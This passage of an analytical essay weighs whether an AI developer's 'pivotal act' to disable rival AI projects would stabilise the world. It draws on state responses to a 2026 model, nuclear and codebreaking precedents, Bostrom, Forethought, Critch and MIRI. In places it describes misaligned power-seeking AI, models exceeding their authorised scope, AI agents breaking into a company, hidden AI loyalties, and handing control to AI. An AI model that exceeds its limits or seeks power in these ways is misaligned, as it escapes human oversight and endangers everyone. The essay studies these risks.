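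States may also not behave this way. Mazarr sees little sign that either the United States or China currently thinks like this. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Cooperation also becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as misaligned systems. But the model shows what calculating states would do given the payoffs Root assumed, and Chinese and American leaders may not see the payoffs that way.

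Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. If he is right, power would never shift far enough at once to create the incentive in the example. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports him. Mythos was a large jump in one field, and another company came close to it within weeks or months. But this evidence comes from before AI does most AI research, and a sudden acceleration would prove him wrong.

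Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines promises not to attack the other side's AI projects with better intelligence, continued investment and much stronger defences. Like A's promise in the example, these promises are weak because a state will be tempted to break them when an attack starts to look worthwhile. He accepts that they wouldn't be enough alone. The defences matter more because they make an attack less worthwhile, regardless of what anyone has promised.

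*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race. In the RAND podcast episode *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger warns that governments are acting on expectations about AGI and may frighten themselves. A developer that says the winner will take everything adds to those fears, even if it has no plan to attack anyone.

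Experts disagree about whether getting through this period quickly would help. In the RAND volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long stretch in which nobody knows what anyone else has, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed makes developers and states cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and a developer preparing a pivotal act would have to keep its work secret.

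### What would the developer's own government do?

Retaliation for a pivotal act would fall on the developer's country as well as the company. If an American company disabled laboratories in China, Chinese leaders would probably assume that Washington had approved it, or at least hold Washington responsible. The US government would therefore want to know about the plan beforehand and would have the means to stop it.

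The developer's own government also faces the problem of the broken promise, because a company that will soon be too powerful to regulate can't credibly promise to keep obeying regulators. But the government is in a much stronger position than any foreign rival, because it controls the police and the courts. In the terms of the example, its chance of winning now is close to 1 and it would lose little in the fight. It can safely wait longer than a rival could, as long as it knows what the company has and acts before the balance of power shifts.

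#### Restriction

The response to Mythos shows how quickly the US government can move. Krishnan reports that Anthropic briefed two government bodies before it announced the model on 7 April 2026. Until then, the administration had preferred to leave AI companies alone. A few days later, Goldstein wrote that only the industry could contain the danger.

On 2 June President Trump's administration issued an executive order that created a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. The order also lets federal officials screen selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards that sent risky requests to a weaker model. On 12 June Amazon told White House officials about a way round the safeguards. The White House responded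 with export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't easily comply, so it withdrew both models. The withdrawal was temporary, and in September 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic had released an updated version, Fable 5.1.

The first order came eight weeks after the announcement, which is longer than the shortest estimate of Anthropic's lead. The export controls came three days after the launch of Fable. So a government can act well within a developer's lead once it is alarmed and has a legal instrument ready, but getting to that stage may take most of the lead.

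These measures would have done little to stop a pivotal act, because they govern who may use a model and when a company may release it. A developer that wanted to use a model against its rivals would keep it private, and neither screening before release nor export controls would prevent its own American staff from running it. To stop them, officials would need to know what the company was training and have some control over how it used the model internally.

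The Stimson Center's article objects instead that the restrictions concentrate control of AI in a few companies and agencies, and that the government could use them to punish a company that displeased it. That suspicion had some basis, because Anthropic and the administration had recently clashed over military use of Claude. The article also predicts that foreign countries will choose Chinese AI if Washington can cut off American models at will. It argues that the effort would be better spent on improving security, and notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the agency responsible for it.

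#### Alliance

A government can also treat a developer as a partner. In April, Krishnan suggested giving one senior official authority over every agency's response to Mythos, and giving operators of power, water and similar systems a classified briefing within thirty days. The encryption warnings of December 2026 came closer to a working partnership, since AI companies first reported to the government in private and then publicly backed its advice.

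Partnering with the developer gives US officials earlier warning than they would get by watching from outside. It also makes the company's capabilities look like the state's, so it could alarm the Chinese government even as it reassures the US government. A foreign government that sees AI companies reporting new attacks on encryption to the NSA will assume that the NSA might use those attacks.

#### Takeover

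No government has nationalised a frontier AI developer, but the United States did something similar with atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of nearly all the material for bombs and control over information about how to make them. The act was easy to carry out because the army had run the bomb project from the start. To nationalise an AI company, the state would have to take over private property and manage researchers who could resign.

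A takeover would also take time, because new managers would have to learn what the model could do and decide how to use it while other companies caught up. If they then used the model to stop every rival, the state would have carried out a pivotal act. Foreign governments would have even more reason to attack first, since a state can combine the model with an army.

#### Keeping options open

RAND's 2026 paper *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* describes seven possible strategies for the United States without choosing between them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises it in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). Under "Dominance", the country leads in AI and suppresses everyone else's projects, which amounts to a pivotal act by the state. Under "Deterrence", it halts its own most advanced work and uses every means, including destruction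 if necessary, to stop foreign programmes. "Acceleration" relies on markets and competition to produce safety along the way. The others are shared development, informal preparation, a verified global halt and, if all else fails, hardened settlements in which some people might survive.

Which of these is best depends on five things that RAND considers uncertain. Two are central to pivotal acts: whether any single actor can get a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress domestic or foreign AI programmes. The others are how close the danger is, whether people can coexist with superintelligence, and whether states can agree to hold back. Because these questions are unresolved, the paper recommends what it calls "Freedom of Action", in which the United States would spend money now on safety research, ways to see what developers at home and abroad are doing, technology to verify agreements,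 and emergency plans.

This is sensible advice under such uncertainty, and knowing more about what developers have would help under almost any strategy. But some options are lost by waiting, and keeping others open is provocative. A government that waits for proof that a decisive lead is possible may get it only once a developer has one. If the United States visibly prepares to destroy foreign AI programmes, their owners will hide and protect them, and the preparations might set off the preventive action that the strategy is meant to avoid. Clark thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration, and compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on its brakes. He is well informed but not impartial, because he helps to run an AI company.

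### The American atomic monopoly

People who discuss a decisive lead in AI often cite the atomic bomb as a precedent. Krishnan writes that Dario Amodei has for years kept copies of Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* on Anthropic's coffee tables and urged staff to read it. From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with the bomb. It knew that others would try to build one but didn't stop them.

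One reason is that the United States had few bombs. Figures the government later released put the stockpile at 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. When officials briefed President Truman on it in April 1947, none of the bombs was assembled. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe.

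The United States also tried to end the danger by agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and controls later. Each side feared that the other would stop cooperating once it had what it wanted, and the plan failed.

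The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. He hoped the threat would be enough. His reasoning closely resembles the case for a pivotal act, because he thought a short period of superiority offered the only chance to prevent something worse. The US government never issued such an ultimatum. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the war Russell feared did not follow.

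The American nuclear monopoly also supports sceptics of MAIM who doubt that rivals can see a threshold coming. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency still put the most probable date for that bomb at mid-1953.

Still, the comparison with the American nuclear monopoly may understate what an AI developer could do. Each new bomb took scarce material and months of work, while a developer can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it can get. Unlike a bomb, a model might also help design its successor or find a rival's laboratories. And it might be able to disable a computer project without killing anyone, so leaders who would never have bombed Moscow might consider using it. The comparison may also overstate the leader's chances, because the American monopoly lasted 49 months and an AI developer's lead would probably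 last only a few. A thief can copy a model as easily as its owner can, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build factories after its spies stole the bomb's design.

### British codebreaking

The other precedent concerns an advantage that works only while it stays secret. During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read a large share of the messages that German forces encrypted with Enigma machines. If the Germans had realised this, they could have changed their methods, so British commanders had to limit how they used the information. Before attacking a convoy that the codebreakers had located, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft where the convoy's crews could see it, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found the convoy.

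Britain limited how it used decrypted German messages to hide that it could read them, so it couldn't act on everything it knew. Historians reject the well-known story that Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry in November 1940 to protect this secret, since the messages hadn't clearly identified the target in time.

The advantage was also fragile. In February 1942 the German submarine service added a fourth rotor to its machines as a precaution, without proof that anyone was reading its messages. Bletchley Park then could not read most of those messages for about ten months.

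A developer that could break its rivals' encryption would have the same problem, because every use would give the victim some evidence. If each use carried a 5% chance of exposure, the secret would more likely than not be out after fourteen uses. The developer could read messages for a long time with little risk, but forging software updates or disabling machines would attract attention at once.

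Someone planning a pivotal act might answer that a single overwhelming use needs secrecy only until it begins. This is the biggest difference from the British case, because Britain needed its source through years of war. But that difference helps the developer only if the first attack stops every rival for good. Any rivals that survive will know about the attack and replace whatever it exploited.

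Britain also had less to fear from other codebreakers. Its advantage came from years of work on particular German machines, though German suspicion alone would have been enough to end it. Today several companies run comparable models and may find the same weakness in a cipher within weeks. Organisations are already replacing older encryption as a precaution, whereas the German navy kept trusting Enigma through several investigations.

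Bletchley Park belonged to a state at war. It employed about 9,000 people at its peak, the law required them to keep their work secret, and most of the public didn't learn what they had done until 1974. A private company can't impose that kind of secrecy. Anthropic, for example, failed to keep Mythos secret until its announcement.

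## Would a successful pivotal act leave a more stable world?

Suppose the company in the invented case uses its model to stop every rival, nobody dies, and the model does exactly what its operators ask. The company now has the only frontier AI. But thousands of people elsewhere still know how to build another one, and the company probably hasn't solved the alignment problem, because it was in a hurry. Whether the world is safer depends on what the company does over the following years and on whether anyone can correct it.

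### Why it might

The most obvious gain is time, since a developer without rivals can test its AI for five years and lose only income. It can also stop anyone from starting a dangerous project later.

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gives the general argument for a single authority. A singleton, as he defines it, can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. It can therefore solve coordination problems, in which everyone acts in their own interest and ends up worse off. His first example is arms races. A singleton needn't be oppressive, since it could be a democratic world republic, or a machine that enforces a few rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. A developer that controlled only AI projects would not meet his definition, but it could still end the AI arms race.

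Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion from glass, metal and a battery. Different people would have destroyed one city after another. He hypothesises that some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilisation unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

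General protection would require much stronger policing within states and much stronger international governance. Bostrom says that one superpower could, in theory, provide this governance if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. He doubts that states would agree in time once they saw the danger, because decades of effort have achieved only limited nuclear disarmament. Both points support the case for a pivotal act.

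However, Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. His argument supports only the power to prevent acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle conflicts that could devastate civilisation. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of such power and doesn't say whether it would be good overall. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Even if Bostrom is right and AI is one of the technologies that make the world vulnerable, his argument would justify only control over dangerous AI projects.

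### Would enforcement ever end?

Someone has to keep looking for new projects after the old ones are gone. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year, about 100 chips will be enough in ten years. The search would have to expand from a few large data centres to every building with a server room.

Bostrom describes how far surveillance might have to go if individuals could cause mass destruction. In his example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. If the developer that carried out a pivotal act needed such a system to prevent new AI projects, a single act would become permanent rule over everyone.

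The best reply is that AI is much easier to control than glass and batteries. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, which favours an agreed moratorium on AI development, argues that enforcement is feasible because training takes massive computing resources, though it would take years to set up. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international inspectorate for the largest projects and suggested tracking their computing power and energy use. Both proposals rely on agreement between states, but a winner could monitor chip factories and large data centres without anyone's agreement and leave private homes alone.

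This reply holds only while dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware, and enforcement also has to work every year. If enforcement had a 1% chance each year of missing a dangerous project, it would have a 90% chance of missing none over ten years but only a 37% chance over a century. It therefore looks much better as a way to gain a decade than as a permanent arrangement, provided the winner uses that decade to find a replacement.

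### What if the winner is wrong about its own AI?

A successful act is very weak evidence that the winner's AI is aligned. Suppose the staff are 80% confident beforehand that it is. An aligned AI would carry out the act because its operators asked, but a misaligned, power-seeking AI might do it just as well because it would also benefit from eliminating rival systems. If both were equally likely to succeed, the staff should still be only 80% confident afterwards, although they would probably feel more confident.

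The act also removes rivals who might have found the mistake. Bostrom observes that a badly run state may lose people to its neighbours, copy their better ideas, or fall behind and be invaded. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so "all the eggs are in one basket". Rivals could have tested the winner's methods or used their own AI to contain a failure.

Defenders can answer that each rival also added another chance of disaster, as the game of two racing developers showed. A winner has time to bring in outside testers and to build a second system by a different method to check the first. Bostrom similarly suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies. These measures would help a great deal, but only a winner that already doubted its own judgement would be likely to take them. That doubt would be reasonable, since models had exceeded their authorised scope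 by 2026.

### Would the winner give the power back?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why a small group with very advanced AI might never have to give up power. Today, even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal to him alone would no longer need their consent, or even that of his closest allies. He could use AI to pursue his goals indefinitely. If he ruled the country that led in AI, he might come to control the rest of the world too.

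Forethought describes two other dangers. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him and have them build the same loyalty into their successors, including any that an army later buys. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that plans strategy, designs weapons and breaks into computers better than any human expert. A successful pivotal act may well give a few people that kind of access, and Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher when only one project is at the frontier.

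A developer might promise to give up its power once the danger had passed. Nobody could enforce that promise when it came due, just as nobody could enforce country A's promise to share the stake with country B. The developer's leaders might also sincerely believe that the danger hadn't passed.

The best reply is to set limits on the winner in advance. Forethought recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, have others audit it for hidden loyalties, and share its abilities with several independent parties. Governments should make sure that no single person can direct enough military AI to seize power. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system could require permission from several independent parties before acting. If five parties each had an independent 10% chance of abusing the power, and at least three had to agree, the chance of abuse would be about 1%, compared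 with 10% if one party held the power alone.

These limits might work for a state that planned an act openly. A company acting in secret would have to avoid most of them, since anyone with a right to inspect the system could also reveal the plan. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Defenders of pivotal acts believe it is necessary, so they could accept nearly all of Forethought's analysis and still disagree with critics of pivotal acts.

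They can also point out that having many developers doesn't guarantee safety from coups. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* argues that as the ability to attack computer systems spreads, a smaller group will be able to disrupt a government at a critical moment. Competition does carry that danger, but the government would have comparable AI to defend itself with, whereas nobody would have comparable AI to resist the winner of a pivotal act.

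Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) replies instead that no single AI or set of values could remain stable and coherent enough to rule the future. If so, a tyranny would eventually break up, but so would its ban on dangerous projects. Someone who fears that the winner will rule forever cannot consistently dismiss its protection as temporary, unless they expect the winner to keep its power but lose interest in the danger.

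Taking power without consent also gives the losers a reason to rebuild in secret, and some of them are states with nuclear weapons. A winner could reduce their resentment by sharing the benefits of its AI or by turning its ban into a treaty that gave them a vote. To do either, it would have to give up some control before the losers had organised.

### Could the winning group run out of time anyway?

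Everything so far assumes that the winner can use the time it gains. The forum post *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* argues that the winner may be in a hurry even with no rivals left, because of "internal time pressure". The post was originally titled "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time", but the author renamed it after readers disputed whether shutting down competing projects would count as a pivotal act.

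The post begins with very generous assumptions. A group of people keep improving a method for making themselves more intelligent, testing each new version on only a quarter of the group as a precaution. They build a limited AI that copies their minds into computers, removes every outside threat, keeps them sane and gives them unlimited time. A majority can vote to launch a far more powerful AI that acts in the world on its own, and can also take the vote away from members whose enhancement has gone wrong.

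The newest and most intelligent members then discover that the latest enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, the newest members will lose their votes and any chance to protect what only they care about. So they have a reason to launch the powerful AI at once, and they are probably good at persuading the others. They might even warn, truthfully, that a future enhancement could produce someone who has alien values and hides them.

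The group already has a popular proposal for the AI's goal and planned to study it for a long time. If the proposal has a hidden flaw, the limited AI won't protect them from it, because it ensures only that they achieve the goal they choose. In a real example from the post, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In one version, imaginary delegates bargain on everyone's behalf, and for years nobody noticed that this gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others. People who are very good at making an AI pursue a goal may be no better than anyone else at finding such a flaw.

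A second example does not involve enhanced minds. Suppose launching the AI requires two thirds of the vote in a referendum, and 70% of voters support one goal, but their share falls by one percentage point a year. After just over three years they would no longer have enough votes, so they may decide to launch the AI before then.

The author concedes that every added detail makes the first story less likely, and offers it only to show that such paths exist. A fair reply is that the group could instruct the limited AI to refuse any launch for a century. Nobody could then gain by hurrying, though factions might spend the century fighting over who gets to vote at the end. The group would also have to set the rule before anyone had a reason to oppose it.

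Compassion would also put pressure on a real winner to move quickly. Bostrom mentions in a note that delay is bad for anyone who cares a lot about people alive now, because they are dying. About 60 million people die each year, and some of the winner's staff would have sick parents or children. If they believed their next AI could cure most diseases, ten more years of testing would seem to mean hundreds of millions of preventable deaths. The developer might cut testing short for that reason, even with no competitors left.

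### What does the act leave behind?

An act that only destroys hardware leaves the winner with the least power and gains the least time. If chip factories doubled their output every year, each year's output would slightly exceed that of all previous years combined. If someone destroyed every chip but left the factories running, the world would therefore replace them within about a year. Destroying the factories too might gain several years, but it would do far more harm to everyone who needs chips for something else.

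A monitoring system can last much longer, but somebody has to run it, and most of the arguments about lasting rule apply to whoever runs it. Even a system kept switched off is dangerous, because a later government could switch it on. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". He also suggests that a system built carefully in calm times might keep a worse one from being built in a panic.

The third possibility is that the winner gives everyone a defence that would make rival projects harmless without closing them. The winner would need no permanent power over anyone, and nobody would have much reason to resist. Bostrom counts a vulnerability as closed once people have a practical way to prevent unacceptable damage, so only this one of the three possibilities could fully close it. The Stimson Center proposes a small-scale version of this idea when it argues for spending on computer security.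 It accepts that restricting Mythos for a time may have been right, but does not consider restriction a lasting answer.

Nobody knows whether a defence against a badly misaligned superintelligence is possible. People can repair software and may be able to detect new diseases early, but an AI far more capable than its opponents might find a weakness nobody had thought of. If attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances, Bostrom's world stays vulnerable permanently, and somebody has to keep monitoring it. The most attractive combination would be to monitor temporarily while defences spread, and to require the monitors to give up their powers on a fixed date.

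### Would the winner hand control to its AI?

A winner with an aligned superintelligence would have to decide how much to leave to it. In late 2026 people began openly debating "handoverism", a plan to let AI systems take charge. The AI might well manage the world better than the company's directors, and it might be the only thing fast enough to monitor every project on Earth.

Both leading companies reject the idea. *Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, quotes at length Amodei's response to claims that Anthropic wanted humanity to surrender some decisions to AI. Amodei said that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, even if AI would decide more efficiently. He also opposes an AI company seizing power, and says this includes seizing it to give it to an AI.

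On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits could rise as safeguards improve. Their essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, warns that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. It says the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control, and it rejects a race that one company wins. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman has also warned against concentrating the power of advanced AI in a few companies or countries.

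Good intentions may not keep people in control while companies compete. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving his own views rather than the company's, Dean Ball imagines a business whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow it down, its owners have a strong reason to stop interfering. When every company does the same, people lose control of the economy without anyone having decided that they should. On his blog Thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that every known alternative to handing control to AI, except not building superintelligence at all, is at least as bad or would soon collapse.

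Critics usually underrate the case that a pivotal act would leave a more stable world. Boaz Barak, a researcher who wants people to stay in control, hopes that closely monitored AI can keep misaligned AI in check. Thezvi objects that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to impose. A developer that had stopped its rivals could impose that cap. It could also stop advancing its AI while people still understood it, because no competitor would overtake it.

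But even without competition between AI developers, airlines and banks would still compete, and they would gain by leaving decisions to AI unless the winner restricted that too. Control can also pass to AI by accident, a danger Altman mentions separately in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A few hundred employees who suddenly had to police the world's computers would depend on their AI for almost everything they knew, so they might lose control even while approving each of its recommendations.

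### When is each case stronger?

Much depends on how dangerous the world would be without the act, and for how long. Suppose competition carries a 2% risk of catastrophe each year. Suppose also that a successful act removes that risk but brings a one-time 30% chance of something equally bad, either because the winner's AI is misaligned or because the winner becomes a permanent tyrant. The act is safer only if the danger would otherwise last about 18 years or more. If competition carries a 10% risk each year, the act is safer if the danger would otherwise last more than about three and a half years.

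The case for stability is therefore strongest if unaligned AI is very likely to kill everyone, no defence is in sight, and dangerous models will need huge data centres for at least another decade. It also depends on the winner having a plan for the time the act buys, letting outsiders check its AI, and sharing control before it acts. The opposite case is stronger if defences can spread within a few years, which would make the act unnecessary, or if dangerous AI will soon run on ordinary hardware, which would make the act very hard to enforce. It is also stronger if a handful of people hold the power and nobody else can inspect what they have built.

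The conditions that depend on the winner conflict with the way most people imagine a pivotal act. A developer that consults outsiders and shares control beforehand will probably lose the surprise it needs to stop its rivals, unless those outsiders include a government powerful enough to stop them openly. Keeping the plan secret gives the developer a better chance of success, but hardly anyone will be able to correct the developer afterwards.

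## Could many actors achieve the same result together?

A developer that acts alone has to hide its plan from the people who might correct it. Several states and companies that each did part of the work would have less to hide, because no single one could disable the others. Critch calls such an effort a pivotal process. He agrees that humanity needs to change course but objects only to getting the whole change from a single company, person or AI system.

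### The AI immune system

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch gives the example of an "AI immune system". Everything connected to the internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much harder to break into, and a network of emitters can use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on the world, but a pivotal process if various companies designed and built the parts and each state installed the emitters on its own territory. Critch asks readers to assume, for the sake of the example, that the system would be enough to make the world safe, and doesn't argue that it would be.

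Critch claims that the process is safer than the act because it can change the world piece by piece rather than all at once. He also claims that it is easier, because it wouldn't keep alarming everyone else and no company would have to hire people willing to attack its competitors. This second claim is in tension with his admission that a given outcome is usually harder for many actors to bring about than for one.

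Suppose the system needs ten countries to install emitters, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing it properly. The chance that all ten succeed is only 35%. Bensinger had this kind of problem in mind when he warned that complicated plans accumulate points of failure. But if each country that fails can try once more with the same odds, the chance that all ten succeed rises to 90%. A secret attack on rivals seldom allows another try, because the survivors will have learned of it. Working piece by piece is therefore an advantage if there is time to repair mistakes, but defenders of pivotal acts doubt that there will be.

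Yudkowsky replied under the post by asking how the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, and whether it would kill their leaders with drones. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that vagueness alone can make a proposal sound less frightening.

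Other readers found technical problems. One thought that a non-nuclear pulse would still need a chemical warhead, so the emitters would amount to missiles. This reader asked what would happen if they were in the United States and the suspected AI was in China. False alarms would then be very dangerous. If the system checked 10,000 data centres a day and was wrong once in a million checks, it would fire at a data centre with no rogue AI three or four times a year. Another reader argued that any software able to recognise a rogue AI would be complicated and need frequent updates, so a capable AI could probably hack it.

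Yudkowsky is right that the immune system needs coercion, since somebody has to inspect the computers and deal with countries that refuse. But it doesn't need a dictatorship. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in well over a hundred countries without governing any of them. It relies on their consent, though, which is a weakness. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later. The world can survive one more nuclear state, but Yudkowsky thinks one careless AI project could kill everyone.

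Critch's claim about safety is stronger if it is about who controls the system. Several states that run it together can check one another, but nobody can check an actor that runs it alone. Bensinger's distinction between causing less harm and preventing more of it limits the claim. A shared process is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but if it takes ten years and a careless developer could cause one within three, the shared process will come too late to prevent that. Bensinger compares a pivotal act to a particular key for a particular lock, not a desperate gamble. If no other act would work, a shared process won't succeed just because it is safer.

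### MIRI's turn to an international halt

The idea of a pivotal act was developed at MIRI, but the institute now works mainly toward an international agreement. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over alignment research, which it thought very unlikely to succeed in time. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that everyone will die if anyone, however well-meaning, builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

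MIRI's governance researchers published a draft agreement two months later. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitored those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the limit is about a twentieth of what a leading model needed in 2023. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a registered, monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

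The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. An H100 does at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen hidden H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit. Better methods would get more out of the same chips, so the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Members could act against dangerous projects in countries that hadn't joined, using military force as a last resort. This resembles deterrence by sabotage, except that states would agree on the red line beforehand.

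MIRI seems to accept most of the argument for a pivotal act but no longer expect that a developer could carry one out. It still holds that an unaligned AI could kill everyone and that somebody has to stop every project. But a pivotal act requires a developer with an AI safe enough to use, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone will have one in time. That leaves an agreement between governments as the best option, even for someone who expects governments to fail.

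Yudkowsky's questions for Critch also apply to MIRI's draft agreement, because it depends on monitoring computers and coercing countries that refuse. MIRI does at least answer those questions openly. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using the time an agreement would provide to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment, and Arbital had listed enhanced human intelligence among its possible pivotal acts. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

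### What has anyone agreed to?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They don't ask for a pause, and the statement isn't binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI responded that the world may need to pace AI at some point.

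According to Fortune (2026), the signatories argue that companies need a way to verify a slowdown and to apply the same rules to everyone at the same time. The earlier game between two developers shows why both are necessary. With a 40% risk, a developer that knew its rival had stopped could still gain 0.20 by racing. Verification would reveal the cheating, but only a penalty worth more than 0.20 would remove the incentive to cheat.

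#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would admit outside evaluators. Second, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He ruled out a halt to training. He thought even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used that time to work on alignment.

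Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. They come from organisations such as METR, which tests frontier models, and have much the same access as employees. They check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic has begun to work with them, and OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of the arrangement, according to thezvi.

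Such evaluators would be well placed to notice a company preparing to use a model against its rivals. They could report the plan, but Amodei's proposal doesn't give them the power to stop it. Their reports could also reassure competitors, who otherwise have only the company's word that it isn't planning an attack. A company could still hide a project from its evaluators.

#### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

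The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. It doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called this approach "self-policing", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes. Under the accord, a company that broke its promise would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

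In the same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei wanted, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

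#### A speed limit in law

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace of development tied to progress in safety. The speed limits would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Officials could also block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei's plan is the only measure taken up by AI companies and the two governments in 2026 that would legally limit the speed of development, and it is still a proposal.

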